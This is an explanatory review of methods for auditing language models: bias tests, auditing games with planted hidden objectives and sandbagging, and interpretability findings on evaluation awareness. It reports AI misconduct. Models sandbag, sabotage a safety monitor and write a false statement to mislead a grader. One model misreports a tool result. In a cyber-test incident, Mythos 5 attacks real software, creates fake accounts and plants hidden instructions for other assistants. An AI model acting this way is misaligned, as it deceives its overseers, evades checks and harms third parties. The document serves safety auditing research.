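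In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested whether such scores predict bias in applications. They made embeddings more or less biased, then used them to build programs that detect hate speech or work out whom a pronoun refers to. A biased program might do worse, for example, when "she" refers to a farmer. Across hundreds of models, they found no reliable correlation between WEAT and the bias of the finished programs. The correlation was moderately positive in a few settings and negative in others, so they advised developers to test applications directly.

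Part of the problem was that the two measures covered different words. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) took the words for the internal score from the application tests, and found a moderate to high correlation for pronouns but little or none for hate speech. In *Choose Your Lenses* (2022), a strong correlation disappeared when the researchers calculated the internal measure on a different dataset. Internal scores thus seem to work best when they use examples from the application itself, but an auditor who has those examples can run the application on them instead.

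### What current models encode and what they decide

For later language models, *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) describes the evidence as mixed. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) reports that biases from a model's initial training can carry over to the tasks people give it. Valderrey Nuñez and Bloem (2026) found a correlation of 0.55 between gender stereotypes in the embeddings of Llama-2-7b-Chat, an older model, and those in its outputs. This correlation accounts for only about 30% of the variation.

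Safety training may weaken the connection further. Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*, report that it lowers the bias models express but not the bias they encode. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) reports a mismatch between the two in models that process images. When a picture left a worker's gender unclear, some models represented florists, nurses and preschool teachers as female but called them male when they had to choose, so an auditor relying on the representation would have predicted the wrong answer.

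Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, tested eight recent models with Chilean surnames, some of which suggest an elite background. For each surname, the models divided 100 points among levels of social status. Gemini 3.6 Flash assigned 62 more points to high status for elite surnames than for common ones. Yet when it scored applicants who differed only in surname, the average difference was 0.01 points. Across the eight models, the correlation between this association of surname with status and unequal treatment was only 0.20.

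With only eight models, however, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. Most of the models also treated the two groups almost equally, which left little inequality to predict. The associations came from the models' answers to prompts, not from their activations. The study does show that a model can make a strong association but barely use it in a decision.

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, examined activations in the open model Gemma-3-12B. They gave it 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was typical of Black or White Americans. It approved 27.1% of the applications with typically Black names and 27.3% of those with typically White names. The decisions differed in only 22 pairs, 12 in one direction and 10 in the other, so any true gap on such applications is probably below one percentage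 point.

But the average activations for the two groups differed. When Tripathy and Buckmann steered the middle layers along this difference, towards the Black names, nearly all of 32 approvals for applicants with White names became denials. They conclude that output tests are not enough, because fair outputs can hide a bias that someone could exploit.

This steering result is weaker than it sounds. To flip nearly all the decisions with a layer's own difference between the groups, the researchers had to push with 40 times that difference. As a control, they steered along differences between names from the same group, which had much less effect. But those differences were much smaller, and the researchers don't appear to have scaled them up to match. The push also rarely turned denials into approvals, so some of its effect may have come from disrupting the model in general.

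Outputs gave better evidence of a hidden weakness. Tripathy and Buckmann had another model search for instructions that would make Gemma favour applicants with White names. Some that it found never mentioned race but opened a gap of up to 28 points, although the most effective ones told Gemma to consider applicants' names. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) revealed no features for race, so an auditor who relied on them would have missed the information that the steering used.

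*Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025) found that an SAE feature for Black patients in two Gemma-2 models also responded to mentions of cocaine and incarceration in hospital notes. Strengthening the feature made the models much more likely to predict that a patient would become belligerent, yet their written reasoning never mentioned race. This is a useful warning about a bias that standard tests might not have checked for.

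But the features were a poor guide to other decisions. Ahsan and Wallace also changed only the patient's stated race in more realistic tasks, such as deciding whether to give pain medication, and found gaps in how strongly the models leaned towards "yes". Switching off the race features had little or no effect on these gaps. Telling the models not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four of five tasks. Race must have influenced those decisions mostly in ways the features didn't capture.

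### Bias in hiring decisions

Instructions against bias also seemed to work in earlier hiring tests. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) checked whether these instructions still worked in more realistic conditions. They took real IT résumés, varied the names and pronouns, and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt contained one of four such instructions.

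In the simple version of the test, the gaps in interview rates were about 2 percentage points or less. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, the racial gap for Mistral Small 24B, an open model, rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6–9 points when they answered only yes or no. Across all the tests, the gaps reached 12 points. The gaps consistently favoured Black over White candidates and women over men, even after the researchers deleted the passages about diversity from Meta's description.

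Small changes to the prompt had effects that were hard to predict. The gaps disappeared for the three commercial models when they had to give reasons before answering. They came back when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. (For that test, the researchers used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone.)

The written reasoning didn't reveal the bias. Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender in the models' justifications. Karvonen and Marks also examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed when the candidate's identity did, and found no acknowledgement of this in its reasoning. In one case, Claude accepted Tamika Williams and rejected Todd Baker with the same résumé. It noted the military background and unpolished format both times, but concluded that Williams had transferable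 skills and that Baker might not be in the top tier.

To remove the bias, the researchers edited the activations of four open models. They used a separate set of artificial texts to find a direction u that distinguishes the two groups, and calculated the midpoint b between the groups' average positions along it. They then replaced each activation v with

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

If the group averages along u are 1 and 3, the midpoint is 2, and activations at 2.8 and 1.1 both move to 2. The part of each activation perpendicular to u stays the same. The researchers did this for race and gender, in every layer and at every token.

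The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually to below 1. It also worked when the résumé had no name but mentioned an alumni network at a historically Black or mostly White university. The race direction came from unrelated texts, so this result suggests that the models were reacting to race and not just to the universities' prestige.

The edit also lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points. In the realistic setting, it raised the share of candidates Gemma-3-12B accepted from 53.5% to 67%, an increase of 13.5 points. The race and gender gaps were at most 12 points each, so raising everyone to the acceptance rate of the best-treated group would increase the average by no more than about 12 points. The edit therefore probably changed more than the model's treatment of race and gender.

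Paired output tests found this bias, an internal edit removed most of it, and further paired tests showed that the edit had worked. The internal work helped explain and repair the bias but didn't verify that the models were fair. Gonen and Goldberg's result also suggests that the edited models may still contain information about race in other directions, which an auditor using a probe could mistake for bias.

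Karvonen and Marks tried to predict bias from the SAE features that most influenced the models' yes-or-no decisions in simple tests, where the models appeared fair. Models with more race and gender features among them seemed to become more biased in realistic settings. But they had few models and many ways to analyse them, so they drew no strong conclusion. They also tried to predict which anti-bias instructions would fail, but the results were inconsistent.

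### Are output tests enough for bias?

The case for relying on output tests is stronger for bias than for rare harms, because 1,000 pairs of résumés were enough to detect a gap of 2 points. Output tests can support the claim that the gap is below 3 points for these applications and this prompt.

A behavioural test's result applies only to the applications and prompt tested. A developer who had run only the simple hiring test would have reported almost no bias in models that favoured some groups by up to 12 points in another setting. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) reports that safety-trained models suppress stereotypes on tasks that look like bias tests but not on other tasks. A refusal to answer can also look like fairness. In *Silenced Biases*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2026) steered models to refuse less often and found unfair preferences that the models' direct responses had hidden.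 The steering acted on the models' internals, but the evidence of bias still came from their answers.

Testers can also automate the search for biases that nobody has thought of. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had a language model read 30 applications, suggest attributes that might affect decisions, and write versions of each application with and without them. The method then compares the tested model's decisions and keeps only attributes that this model rarely gives as a reason. Testing 100 irrelevant attributes at the usual 5% threshold would produce about five false discoveries, so the method uses a stricter threshold when it tests more attributes.

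In tests of seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions, the method found familiar race and gender biases without anyone specifying them. It also found that some models favoured Spanish speakers for a job that didn't require Spanish, or loan applicants who wrote formally. Most gaps were between 2 and 6 points. When the researchers secretly instructed a model to be biased, the method detected 85% of the planted biases.

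The method can still find only what the language model suggests. It also searches for attributes of applicants, while the bias that Karvonen and Marks found depended on the employer's description and the wording of the prompt. Arcuschin and colleagues used a single job description for all their hiring tests.

Testers could also vary the context. If they drew 300 contexts at random from real use and found no large gap in any of them, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such contexts have one, provided that each test was big enough to detect it. An employer is in a better position than a developer, who doesn't know before release how every customer will use the model. The employer knows its own prompt and can run paired tests on its own applications.

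Internal methods could be most useful for these unknown contexts. Karvonen and Marks derived their directions from artificial texts, and the edit still worked with real résumés and several employers' descriptions. This makes it more plausible that the edit would also work for an untested employer. A developer deciding on a release would benefit even more from an internal score that predicted the size of the gap in new contexts, but nobody has yet shown that any score predicts it reliably.

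## Contests to find planted flaws: does internal access help auditors?

The researchers who measured bias in hiring had decided in advance what to look for. An auditor examining a new model often doesn't know what is wrong with it, or whether anything is. That makes the audit hard to score, because if the auditor finds nothing, the model may be sound or the auditor may have missed a flaw.

Researchers test auditing methods on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. In an auditing game, one team plants a flaw and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is. Researchers can repeat the game with different tools to test whether auditors with access to a model's internals find more than those who can only talk to it.

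### A hidden objective

Much later work builds on a game from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025). The flaw they planted in a chatbot was a hidden objective to exploit the systematic mistakes that reward models can make when they score a chatbot's answers during its training. The chatbot did whatever it believed a reward model would score highly, even if that was bad for the user.

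Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who used the same flaw to test natural language autoencoders (NLAs), describe how the model was trained to have it. The model first learned from documents about an invented University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as liking chocolate in recipes and disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

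*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the hidden objective, so auditors can sometimes find a flaw that a model has learned to hide. But four teams are too few to compare tools. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also write that earlier successes at this task relied crucially on access to the training data. That data includes invented documents that describe the biases in plain English, so an auditor who finds the documents hardly needs to look inside the model.

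### Automated auditors

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh each time. Researchers can therefore run the same game with agents often enough to compare tools. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, describes an agent that played the reward-model game with a chat window, internal tools and a search engine for the training data. It won 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its early guesses. When many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Even that figure may overstate how well the agents would do on a new game, since Anthropic also used this one to develop the agent.

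Anthropic concluded that the internal tools and the data search were both key to winning. But one of the internal tools, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), depended on the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the flawed model, but failed with one trained on data without the invented documents. They suspect that an SAE trained on the flawed model's data may be little more than a complicated search engine for incriminating documents.

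In their own test, they therefore trained an NLA and an SAE on general text that didn't include those documents. They audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with the reward-model flaw, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it didn't know about the original game. To win, the auditor had to establish that the audited model knew its odd behaviour exploited documented errors of reward models.

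Agents with the NLA could do this without any training data. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate, and found NLA descriptions that identified this as a case of "known reward model biases". Some descriptions mentioned the Oxford study. The SAE didn't reliably help, with or without training data. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea of reward-model bias.

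The NLA also helped agents that could search all the training data. It gave no benefit to agents that could search only the first-stage data, which contained the invented documents. Those agents found the documents almost immediately by searching for terms like "reward model". They did better than the agents with all the data, which mostly searched the later stages because they expected the problem to have started there.

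It isn't clear how much of the NLA's output came from the activations and how much came from information it already contained. It began as a copy of the flawed model, so it contained some information from the invented documents. The researchers also trained it on a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. The output of NLAs for a later layer often mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

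The definition of winning also favoured internal tools, because whether a model contains information about the cause of its odd behaviour is a question about its internals. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know what it will do. The agents with NLAs did not find significantly more odd behaviours than those without, although an auditor who had found the cause might be expected to find more of its effects.

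### Fourteen flaws in 56 models

A tool that reveals one flaw may be useless for others, so Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 flaws in Llama-3.3-70B. Some, such as constant flattery, affect many answers. Others appear only in certain contexts, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, or praise given only to researchers at Anthropic.

The researchers planted each flaw in two ways. Some models learned from sample conversations that showed the behaviour, and others from 40,000 documents about invented tests in which the model had displayed it. Many of these models admitted the flaw when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to, using two methods. The milder method showed them answers that did not reveal the flaw, while the stricter one also penalised confessions. Combining the two ways of planting a flaw with the two ways of hiding it gave four versions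 of each flaw, or 56 models in total. According to Anthropic, models that had learned from documents confessed on more than half of new test prompts before this training, and the stricter method reduced that to below 2%.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and it usually had one other tool. At the end it made ten guesses and won if any was right. It audited each model 16 times with each tool.

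The three most successful tools needed only more control over the prompt than a chat window offers. With text completion, the model continues a piece of raw text outside any conversation. With user sampling, it writes the user's next message instead of its own answer. With prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer and the model continues from there. An outside auditor might need the developer's permission for this, but would not need access to weights or activations.

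| What the agent had in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Any of the top three tools without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester, using its standard scenarios | 30.9% |
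| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Besides honesty steering, the white-box tools were steering towards confession, SAEs, activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about activations) and the logit lens, which shows what words the model would predict from an intermediate layer. Among models given the milder training against confession, the five tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for those that had learned from documents, but made almost no difference for those that had learned from conversations. Among models given the stricter training, the tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 percentage points for those that had learned from documents and 3.8 for those that had learned from conversations.

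These four groups are equally large, so overall the white-box tools changed the success rate by less than half a point. Honesty steering accounts for much of this poor average, because it made models report flaws they didn't have and the agent wasted time on false leads. Together, the other four tools did about 3 points better than chat alone, while each of the three best prompting tools did at least 16 points better.

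Even the improvement in the first group may be partly due to tuning. The researchers had developed their tools on 12 of the 56 models, and six of those were among the 14 models in this group. One had a hidden bias against AI regulation, which the agent identified in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone and in 8 with an SAE. The SAE had shown features related to AI governance and criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy. But the agent identified the same bias in 14 audits with activation oracles, and in 15 each with prefilling and text completion with a helper.

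The prompting tools helped much less on models that had learned their flaw from conversations than on models that had learned it from documents. Text completion succeeded more than 80% of the time on the document-trained models, probably because continuing a document is close to how they had learned the flaw. When the conversation-trained models had also received the stricter training, the average success rate across all tools was 22%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

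### Good tools and poor auditors

A tool that reveals the right clue doesn't necessarily lead an auditor to the flaw. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. In two-thirds of the audits that offered text completion without a helper, the auditing agent never used it. When the agent could prefill the start of the model's response, it often chose words the model would probably have written anyway.

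Clues can also distract auditors. Agents that read Petri's transcript summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with only chat, and half of them used those questions to test ideas from the transcripts, such as self-preservation. Agents with only chat found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but agents with Petri's transcripts found it in only 37. The transcripts did help with another flaw, giving in to users who are wrong, which agents found 41 times with the transcripts and 17 times with only chat.

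The agent also misinterpreted some useful clues. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that passed only the given tests. The SAE had a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, which was close to the answer, but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and code. It made the same kind of mistake with clues from outputs. Petri's summaries of one model directly described how its enthusiasm grew during a conversation, but the agent took this for flattery.

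The agent was a fairly small model, so a better auditor might get more out of both the internal tools and conversation. These results can't show which gain would be larger.

### When some of the models are sound

Every model in AuditBench had a flaw, and the agent knew it was looking for one. It had ten guesses, and at least nine could be wrong without penalty. The benchmark therefore can't measure how often an auditor would report a flaw in a model that has none.

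The UK's AI Security Institute used a game to test whether internal access helps auditors detect sandbagging, which means deliberately hiding an ability during a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared two models that sandbagged and three that did not, and a separate blue team had to say which were which.

The red team trained both sandbaggers to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a secret signal. One of them, Cedar, did so on most kinds of test. When asked how many musical instruments were in a list of 11, it counted item by item and got 8. The weaker model made a similar mistake and got 6. Cedar gave the right answer when the prompt included the signal. The other sandbagger, Oak, imitated the weaker model only on a set of hacking puzzles. The red team also gave some of the models odd but harmless habits to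 make false alarms more likely.

The blue team first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and running linear probes for deception. It then had another 80 person-hours in which it could also fine-tune the models. These were its estimates of the probability that each model was sandbagging:

| Model | What it really was | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
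| Cedar | Sandbagger on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking puzzles | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Sound, with many double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Sound, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Sound | 95% | 95% |

The team classified one of the five models correctly before fine-tuning and two afterwards, while tossing a coin would get two or three right on average. Its report even said that Cedar was the only model that should be deployed. Yew was a copy of a small model that the team already had as a trusted reference, with extra layers that did nothing. The team expected more from a model that seemed larger, and so its ordinary mistakes looked suspicious. (Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its confidence, because the rules required at least 90% to win.)

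Looking inside would have helped somewhat. The probes, which used the instructions to pretend to be honest or dishonest, gave Cedar clearly raised scores on many tests where its transcripts looked innocent, but the blue team didn't trust the probes enough to act on these scores. The double negatives also set off the probes, and the team could see this but couldn't correct for it. Maple seemed deceptive only because the team had compared its scores with too small a set of ordinary conversations. In noughts and crosses, Cedar's probe scores tended to be higher when it played well than when it blundered on purpose.

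The rules also favored internal tools over output tests, because they let the red team train its models to evade output tests but not internal detectors. However, the red team chose the double negatives because it had seen such habits disrupt probes before.

Fine-tuning on a single correct answer finally exposed Cedar. Its scores rose sharply, even on some tests other than the one the answer came from. The same method would have raised Oak's score on the hacking puzzles by about 35 points, but the team ran out of time before trying it. Like other tests that use fine-tuning, this one still relies on the model's answers. It can also raise false alarms, since one example raised Baobab's score on a set of science questions by 10 points.

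After the game, Taylor and colleagues tried sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the two models they now knew were sandbagging. Some of the most active features concerned programming errors, hedging and refusal, which might have made an auditor suspicious. But on the same tests, the unmodified model's most active feature was for explaining why it couldn't fulfil an unethical request, although it hadn't refused anything. The researchers remained divided on whether SAEs would have helped.

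Auditors can do much better with outputs alone if the models don't hide their flaws. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic and added two sound versions. An automated tester produced about 2,100 transcripts, and one researcher had two hours to judge the five models. He got all five right, which had a 1 in 32 chance of happening by coin toss. In one transcript, a model that had to repair a crashing safety monitor stopped the crashes by making the functions that detect misbehaviour return nothing.

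The automated tester's overall report and average scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. The tester had also produced incriminating transcripts for the other two and usually described each one correctly, but they got lost among thousands of others. The researcher found them by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. Better use of existing outputs can therefore matter as much as a new source of evidence. Treutlein and colleagues caution that they didn't train the saboteurs to conceal anything, and that a model that recognised the audit might have behaved well throughout.

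### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Internal inspection has a clearer advantage when the auditor also has the model from before the flaw was introduced. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared the activations of models before and after training on a narrow subject. The training shifted the activations so strongly that simple tools could reveal the subject. Sheshadri and colleagues recount that an agent with these differences identified the subject significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model.

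Shone and Dunlap similarly compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. They studied models with backdoors, models that misbehave broadly after training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, and models that have picked up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated outputs. They found neurons behind the trained behaviour and used them to build auditing methods that work from the weights, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. These methods could be particularly useful for backdoors, which output tests can easily miss.

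A company that adapts an existing model, or checks an update from a supplier, could use such a comparison if it has both sets of weights. In the sandbagging game, the rules forbade the blue team from working out which models the red team had started with. For an entirely new model, the best comparison is with an earlier stage of its own training. The differences would include everything the model had learned since, which would make a flaw much harder to pick out.

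### Are planted flaws like natural ones?

The strong traces that Minder and colleagues found are also a reason to doubt these contests. A flaw that develops gradually, from many kinds of training data, could be more diffuse in the activations than one planted with a short burst of training on one subject. Internal tools may therefore do worse on real models than in the contests. Some of the prompting tools probably would too, because there usually aren't 40,000 documents describing a natural flaw.

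Natural flaws could also be easier to find, since nobody has tried to hide them. The red team trained Cedar directly to underperform, so it didn't need to reason about when to do so. A model that chose on its own to sandbag might need to, and a monitor could read its reasoning. It might also represent more clearly that it was holding back, which could make probes work better. But Taylor and colleagues warn that such a model might resist fine-tuning in ways that Cedar didn't.

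The success rates from these games are uncertain estimates for real audits. Even if they carried over exactly, an audit that found nothing wouldn't justify much confidence in a model. If a model had a 10% chance of a hidden flaw, a clean audit at the 58% success rate of AuditBench's best tool would lower that chance only to about 4.5%, assuming no false alarms. At the 22% average success rate for the hardest group of models, the chance would fall only to about 8%.

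Nobody knows the rate of false alarms either. The researcher in Treutlein and colleagues' game raised none, but the game included only two sound models, so the true rate could still be as high as 78% (at 95% confidence). In the sandbagging game, the blue team at first wrongly suspected all three sound models, though the red team had designed two of them to look suspicious. To show with the same confidence that an auditor accuses fewer than 10% of sound models, researchers would have to test at least 29 sound models without a false alarm.

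## What internal inspection has found before release

When developers release a model, they usually publish a system card, a report on the model and the tests it went through. Some of Anthropic's recent cards include findings from examining the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. How much such a finding adds depends on whether the model's outputs had already revealed the problem and how the researchers checked their interpretation of the activations.

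### Steering away the suspicion of a test

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, often said during safety tests that it seemed to be in a test, and it behaved unusually well when it said so. Its good results could therefore have been a reaction to being tested. According to its system card, Anthropic's researchers found directions in the model's activations that represent the idea of a fake or suspicious situation, and steered the model away from them. The model then misbehaved more often in some tests, though generally no more often than earlier Claude models.

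With output tests alone, a developer can only approach this question by making the scenarios more realistic. Steering instead changes how the model represents the same scenario. But the evidence is still the model's behaviour, and it covers only the directions that the researchers found. If the model also represented its suspicion in some other way, that suspicion could still have led it to behave well. Steering can also disrupt a model more generally, so some of the extra misbehaviour may have had nothing to do with suspicion.

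### Tracing odd behaviour in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders (NLAs) in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. This was visible from the outputs alone, but the cause wasn't obvious. In one case, the prompt mentioned vodka and the model answered in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the NLA's descriptions already referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared. When they changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

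The researchers examined five such transcripts, each with a different language. The descriptions mentioned that language well before the model used it, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. The model seemed to have inferred from very slight cues that the user's first language wasn't English. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, in which someone had translated a foreign prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They later found training data that fit this pattern.

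This is the most convincing of the published cases, because the training data confirmed a guess based on the activations. The finding also gave the developer something specific to fix. But the model switched languages in all five transcripts, so they don't show how often an NLA would mention Russian when the model then answers in English.

The researchers also investigated maths problems on which the model kept calculating one answer, such as 24, but writing a wrong one, such as 48. In this case, they already suspected that the model had memorised problems with incorrect answers.

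An automated audit of Opus 4.6's behaviour found the misreported tool result, where the model answered 491 although its tool had returned 492. Looking inside the model helped researchers assess whether it had intended to deceive. The NLA's descriptions referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore think that the model registered the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive. The attribution graph supports part of this account, since it traces the answer to the model's own earlier calculation. The rest depends on the absence of deception from the NLA's descriptions of earlier tokens, which is weaker evidence because NLAs miss things. Still, a developer would want to know the difference, because a model that relies too much on its own arithmetic needs a different remedy from one that deceives its users.

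### Suspicion that the model doesn't mention

In all these cases, someone had noticed strange behaviour first. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, is different because it may not show in the transcript. In one run of the blackmail test, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail the engineer and its reasoning never mentioned a test, but the NLA's description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

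Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that a model suspected it was being tested in 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities. They used the NLA to describe 50 random tokens from each response, and counted the transcript as showing awareness of a test if a grading model found it in any of the 50 descriptions. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand, and their grades matched the grading model's on 97% of them.

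The NLA flagged awareness in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of the 16 evaluations. The model stated suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts only on the blackmail test, so someone reading the transcripts would have missed most of what the NLA flagged.

The researchers treated the 4% rate in ordinary coding conversations as an approximate noise floor. But that figure comes from 2 transcripts out of 50, so the true rate could be from about 0.5% to 14%, and an evaluation with a rate of 6% or 7% might not differ from ordinary use. The better evidence is that the readings changed as predicted when the researchers compared tests with real use, steered the model, or made the prompts more realistic.

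They also re-examined transcripts from the original audit of Opus 4.6, in which Anthropic had steered the model away from evaluation awareness on nine alignment evaluations. On six of these, both the NLA's readings and the model's stated suspicion were near zero even without steering. On the other three, both fell steadily as the steering became stronger.

The rates also depend on how many tokens the researchers sample. If each description had an independent 1% chance of mentioning a test, sampling 50 tokens would flag about 40% of transcripts (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), and sampling 100 would flag about 63%.

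Sampling also partly explains why the NLA missed suspicions that the model stated openly on the blackmail test. If the statement takes up 1% of a long response, a random sample of 50 tokens will miss it about 60% of the time.

The kind of test a model recognises matters. Problem descriptions in SWE-bench, a set of software problems, sometimes mentioned the benchmark by name. A model has no obvious reason to write different code because it recognises a programming test, but it may have a reason to be more honest if it recognises a test of honesty. The share of transcripts in which the model suspected a test doesn't show whether it acted on that suspicion.

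Asking the model afterwards whether the conversation came from an evaluation would take fewer resources. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think this might work too, but give two reasons to prefer the NLA. A model that rereads the whole conversation might connect clues that it hadn't connected at the time, and a deceptive model might lie. They planned to use the NLA in future audits to check for unspoken awareness of being tested.

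### Unspoken reasoning about a grader

During training, Claude Mythos Preview was told to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and added a variable to its script stating that it had used none. According to the NLA's descriptions, the model was thinking about whatever would grade its work and meant the variable to mislead that grader. The model wrote nothing about a grader or an intent to mislead it.

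A program that searched the script for macros would have caught the violation, and a person who read the script would probably have guessed the purpose of the false statement. The NLA provided more direct evidence of the motive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues followed up with the experiment in which editing "reward" to "penalty" made Opus 4.6 choose odd numbers more often. Because that experiment used a different model, it supports the claim that NLAs can pick up reasoning about rewards but doesn't confirm this reading of Mythos Preview.

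### Later measurements

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced one underlying model with two levels of safeguards. Its system card includes a measure of evaluation awareness based on the model's internals. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the internal evidence linked awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made.

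Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 on 43% of transcripts. Among earlier models, Opus 5.5 did so on 36%, Mythos 5.1 on 35% and Opus 5 on 32%. These rates can't be compared with those for Opus 4.6, which came from a different procedure that didn't require any connection to a choice.

If the measure is accurate, the model's suspicion that it was being tested influenced its behaviour in more than 40% of the transcripts meant to show how it normally behaves. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how large this influence was or whether it made the behaviour better or worse.

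A rough calculation shows why the size matters. Suppose the model misbehaves in 1% of all transcripts, and only in the 57% where suspicion plays no part. Its rate of misbehaviour in those is about 1.8%, which is the better estimate for real use if the model would have misbehaved at the same rate in the other 43% without its suspicion. But the scenarios that arouse suspicion probably also contain the strongest temptations, so the true figure could be much higher. Steering, as with Sonnet 4.5, could provide a more direct estimate.

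Independent researchers can study the same question in models with public weights. In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) tested 11 such models on 400 descriptions of situations, half evaluations and half real use. Linear probes generally distinguished the two better than the models did when asked. For the smallest Llama model, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.87, while the model's own answers were right 51% of the time.

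The gap may be smaller than it looks. A model that always answers "evaluation" has an accuracy of 50%, even if it is more confident about the real evaluations, whereas AUROC would count that difference in confidence. The small Llama model also gave a usable answer to only 60% of the questions. Manek reports each probe's result at the layer that did best on the test questions, which favours the probes. Larger models weren't consistently more aware by this measure. In the Gemma 2 family, the AUROC fell from 0.76 for the smallest model to 0.59 for the largest.

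### A failure after release

In July 2026, about a month after Claude Mythos 5's release, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a routine test of the model's hacking skills. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations.

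In the worst case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, hiding malicious code in software that others rely on. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model submitted a malicious change to a real software project and created several fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. It also left hidden instructions for other AI coding assistants. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that the institute discovered the incident when its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems, and that no real-world harm resulted.

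This failure was common enough for output tests to find. If 9 in 43 runs go wrong, ten runs under the same conditions have about a 90% chance of including at least one failure. The hard part was thinking of those conditions and creating them safely. Before the release, METR (2026), an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, gave Mythos 5 some of its hardest software tasks to find out what the model could do. The results give little evidence about whether the model would respect limits while doing such tasks.

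Afterwards, AISI wanted to know why the model had attacked. During the incident, it had called its targets "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes the institute as not yet sure when the model understood that it was acting in the real world.

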